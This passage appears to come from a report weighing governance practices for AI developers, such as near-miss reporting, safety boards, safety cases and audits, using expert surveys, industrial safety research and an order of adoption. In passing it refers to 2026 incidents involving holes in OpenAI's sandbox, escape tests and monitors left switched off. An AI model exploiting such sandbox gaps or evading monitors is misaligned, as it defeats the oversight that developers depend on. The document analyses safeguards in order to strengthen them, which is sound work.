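The experts also put audits and near-miss reporting ahead of boards and the three lines, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. The audits scored here examine a company's practices, so they are closer to the governance audits that got 1.34 than to the model audits that got 1.80. The four lowest means in the table differ by only 0.10, less than the standard error of any of them, so the survey results don't establish their order.

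Experts also supported nearly everything in the survey. The average rating across all 50 statements was 1.39, and only 4.5 percent of the answers expressed disagreement. The survey paper suggests that abstract wording may have raised agreement, since a statement in favor of a risk committee did not specify the committee's powers. The survey also didn't ask what any practice would cost, so experts could easily support all six.

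The questionnaire left out safety cases and staff surveys. When the experts could suggest additions, someone proposed the three lines of defense and someone else independent safety and ethics advisory boards. A third suggestion, that companies should promote internal criticism and evaluate whether they were succeeding, comes close to a safety-culture survey. Each of these ideas came from a single respondent.

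People inside and outside AI companies may see internal audit differently. Respondents from the companies gave it an average score of 1.12 and other respondents gave it 1.55, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger survey could check this and also include safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power, whom the paper suggests adding next time.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the exercise for these six practices. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts when a model becomes dangerous enough to require action. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and assigned the most responsibility for dealing with them to AI developers and to governance actors such as regulators, but they did not rate these practices.

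The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses companies, so it doesn't rank practices either. It found that their safety frameworks sometimes lacked truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. This supports two conditions in the minimum versions: an auditor the company does not choose and a committee that can say no. The 2023 survey is still the closest thing to a direct check, but its respondents answered before most companies had published a framework and three years before the Hugging Face incident.

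### Do the practices work only in combination?

Scoring the practices separately may be a mistake if they depend on each other. Auditors need someone to have kept records, and directors can veto a dangerous test only if they hear about it. A reporting system needs employees who are willing to use it and a manager who has to respond to them.

Suppose the people who can stop a test learn about 20 percent of serious problems and act on 20 percent of those, so the company deals with 4 percent of all serious problems. Suppose also that a reporting system would raise the share they learn about to 50 percent, and a committee with a veto would raise the share they act on to 80 percent.

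| What the company adopts | Learns about | Acts on | Deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Reporting only | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Committee only | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Both | 50% | 80% | 40% |

In an example with invented percentages, reporting alone adds 6 percentage points and the committee alone adds 12, but the two together add 36. Effects would multiply similarly wherever one practice provides information and another provides the authority to use it.

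Adopting one practice can also make another worth adopting. Suppose a committee costs 8 units, is worth 20 if it works and causes an extra loss of 2 if it fails. It breaks even when its chance of working is (8 + 2) / (20 + 2), or about 45 percent. If that chance is 30 percent without a reporting system and 50 percent with one, the committee is worth adopting only once the reporting system exists.

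Practices can also interfere with each other, as when the people in each line of defense become less careful because they expect another line to catch mistakes. An engineer who has just spent a week with an outside auditor may have little patience for an internal one. Whether the practices help each other more than they interfere is partly an empirical question, and there is some evidence from other industries.

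### Evidence on whole safety-management systems

Airlines, railways and chemical plants often combine such practices in a safety-management system, a planned and documented way of managing hazards. A typical system includes accountable managers, hazard identification, investigations, audits and monitoring of results. If the parts work only in combination, these systems should have better results than the parts used separately.

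*Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) reviewed research on systems meant to protect workers. Most of the results were favorable, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), but the studies were few and only moderate in quality. The review could not recommend for or against any particular system. The UK's Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, which appraises medical reviews, judged the review generally well conducted and found that its conclusions reflected the limits of the studies.

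The Australian Transport Safety Bureau later commissioned a review that also covered rare disasters. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) found 2,009 articles, of which 37 met its criteria. Only 14 dealt with preventing rare disasters, and the other 23 with ordinary workplace safety. About half of the 37 used objective measures such as accident rates, while the rest relied on what people said about safety.

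Two studies, in manufacturing and the chemical industry, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with certified systems. But companies that get certified may have been more careful to begin with. The only randomized trial among the 37 studies did not measure safety outcomes.

The studies differed on which parts of a system mattered. In Thai construction, accident rates were lower at companies that investigated incidents, audited their work, managed subcontractors and offered safety incentives. In a study of US manufacturers, the important parts appeared to be finding hazards, tracking efforts to control them and promoting employees' health. Dutch researchers had more success with measures that got workers and managers talking constructively. Management commitment and communication about safety came up most consistently in the studies based on people's own reports.

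Thomas suggested that the benefit might come from the sophistication and effort a company applies across the whole system. If so, a company could have all the right parts and get little from them because nobody took them seriously. But his suggestion is hard to test, because often researchers can only learn how much effort a company made by asking its managers.

The evidence for whole systems is no better than the evidence for the best single practices. The random inspections in California and the audit experiment in Gujarat each measured the effect of one change, and both provided stronger evidence than almost anything in the two reviews. They also suggest that one part of a system can work without the rest, although each depended on a regulator with real powers. Whole systems would score about 2 on the evidence scale, because the observational studies are mostly favorable but mainly cover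 worker injuries.

More recent work has done little to change this. The International Transport Forum's *Safety Management Systems* says many experts believe these systems have improved safety, but this is hard to demonstrate because suitable statistics are lacking. *The implementation of safety management systems in healthcare* (2025) adds that a system must fit its setting to be effective. This is a reason for an AI developer not to copy an airline's system without adapting it.

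Thomas also saw a danger in continually adding programs to a safety-management system. Companies limit what they spend on safety, so each new program may take time and effort from the ones that matter most. He observed that these systems tend to keep growing because few managers would dare to propose dropping a component. An AI developer that adopted all six practices at once could easily carry them all out poorly.

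Some measures may need no trial, just as nobody runs an experiment on whether parachutes work. This argument is persuasive for investigating accidents, because a company can't reliably prevent a repeat without learning what happened. It is much less persuasive for a survey or a committee, which prevents harm only if several people do the right thing afterward.

### An order of adoption

If the practices depend on each other and resources are limited, the order in which a company adopts them matters. By the earlier estimates, the minimum versions of all six would take about 12 full-time employees: five for the three lines of defense, three for the safety board, two for near-miss reporting, and about two for the other three practices together. Audit fees and delays to research would be additional.

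For a developer starting from nothing, the dependencies suggest this order:

1. **Near-miss reporting and a first survey.** Together they need two or three people and supply information that the other practices use. The survey can identify teams whose members would be afraid to file a report. The company should also name an owner for each major risk at this stage, so that every report goes to someone who has to respond. That is the cheapest part of the three lines of defense.
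2. **The safety board.** Some reports will criticize the managers who receive them, so employees need a way to reach someone above those managers. The board's staff can read the reports from the beginning and follow up on any that managers dismiss.
3. **Safety cases.** By the next major training run, the authors can use several months of near misses to decide which hazards to cover. If the challenger and the manager disagree, the board can settle it.
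4. **The external audit.** The auditor can now compare a year of reports, decisions and safety cases with what happened. The company should start setting up the industry fund much earlier, because it needs the agreement of other developers.
5. **The rest of the three lines.** An independent risk function and an internal auditor are the most expensive additions in staff. They make sense if the external audit finds that teams regularly ignore limits between one major decision and the next.

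This order differs from the ranking. Audits score higher than safety boards and safety cases but come later because they have more to examine once those practices have produced records. Gomez and colleagues say an internal auditor might check, among other things, board oversight, safety committees and procedures for escalating concerns, all of which must operate for a while before anyone can judge them. An early audit could still be useful if it showed that the records did not exist.

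A company about to start an unusually dangerous training run should write the safety case first, because the run will start before a reporting system can collect a year of reports. Developers that already have some of the practices should add the ones they lack. OpenAI, for example, has a board committee with a veto and has introduced safety cases, so a confidential reporting system with protection for employees would probably add more than another layer of review.

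The White House Accord requires a different order, starting with internal control teams and outside auditors. It contains no near-miss system or survey, so auditors may find few records of near misses to examine in the first year. The companies could reduce this problem by opening a reporting channel now, which would take weeks and would not need anyone else's agreement.

Adopting the practices one at a time also makes it easier to see what each one contributes. If the number of serious problems that reach the directors doubles after the reporting system opens, the company could reasonably attribute the increase to that system, which it could not do if it had introduced all six practices in the same month. But a developer that took two years to adopt all six might train several generations of models in the meantime, so the first three steps should probably take only months.

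### Would better engineering do more?

Another objection is that all six practices concern how people make decisions, while the 2026 incidents had technical causes, such as holes in OpenAI's sandbox and a configuration error. On this view, hiring a few more security engineers would help more than setting up a committee.

Some research on other industries supports the objection. Thomas describes a European study of sites with major industrial hazards, where a standard audit of safety management could not predict injuries or leaks. An American study of several industries found no real relationship between everyday safety and rare disasters. A company can apparently look well managed without being any less likely to have an accident. The Future of Life Institute reports a related complaint about some technical methods for monitoring AI models, that "detection is not prevention". Audits, reports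 and surveys have the same limitation, because finding a problem such as a hole in a sandbox doesn't fix it.

The best reply is that management decisions determine which faults engineers look for. An engineer could have switched on OpenAI's existing monitors for the July tests, but someone had to decide that the tests needed them. More skilled engineers might not have changed that decision, or the decision to let the tests continue after an alert.

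In a hypothetical company, engineers examine half of the systems and find 80 percent of the serious faults in them, or 40 percent of all serious faults. Better tools that raised their success rate to 90 percent would bring the total to 45 percent. Examining 90 percent of the systems at the old success rate would bring it to 72 percent. The advantage of examining more systems would disappear if the engineers already examined almost all of them.

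Nobody can report or audit a software flaw that nobody knows how to look for, and a committee cannot design a stronger sandbox. Engineers should fix a known flaw before anyone spends a week writing a safety case. The six practices also compete with engineering for the same scarce specialists.

Each practice should therefore lead to technical work. A challenger can ask for new escape tests, an auditor can check that a monitor is running, and the team that handles near misses can check after three months whether a fix still works. If a year of meetings and reports leads to no such work, the objection holds for that company.

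Developers could test the argument on their own records by checking, for each serious incident, whether anyone at the company knew about the fault beforehand. OpenAI's wider review of its models' activity should provide plenty of cases. If employees knew about most of the faults, better reporting and clearer authority would probably prevent more harm than extra engineers. If nobody knew about most of them, the company should spend the money on finding faults, starting with the systems it has never tested.
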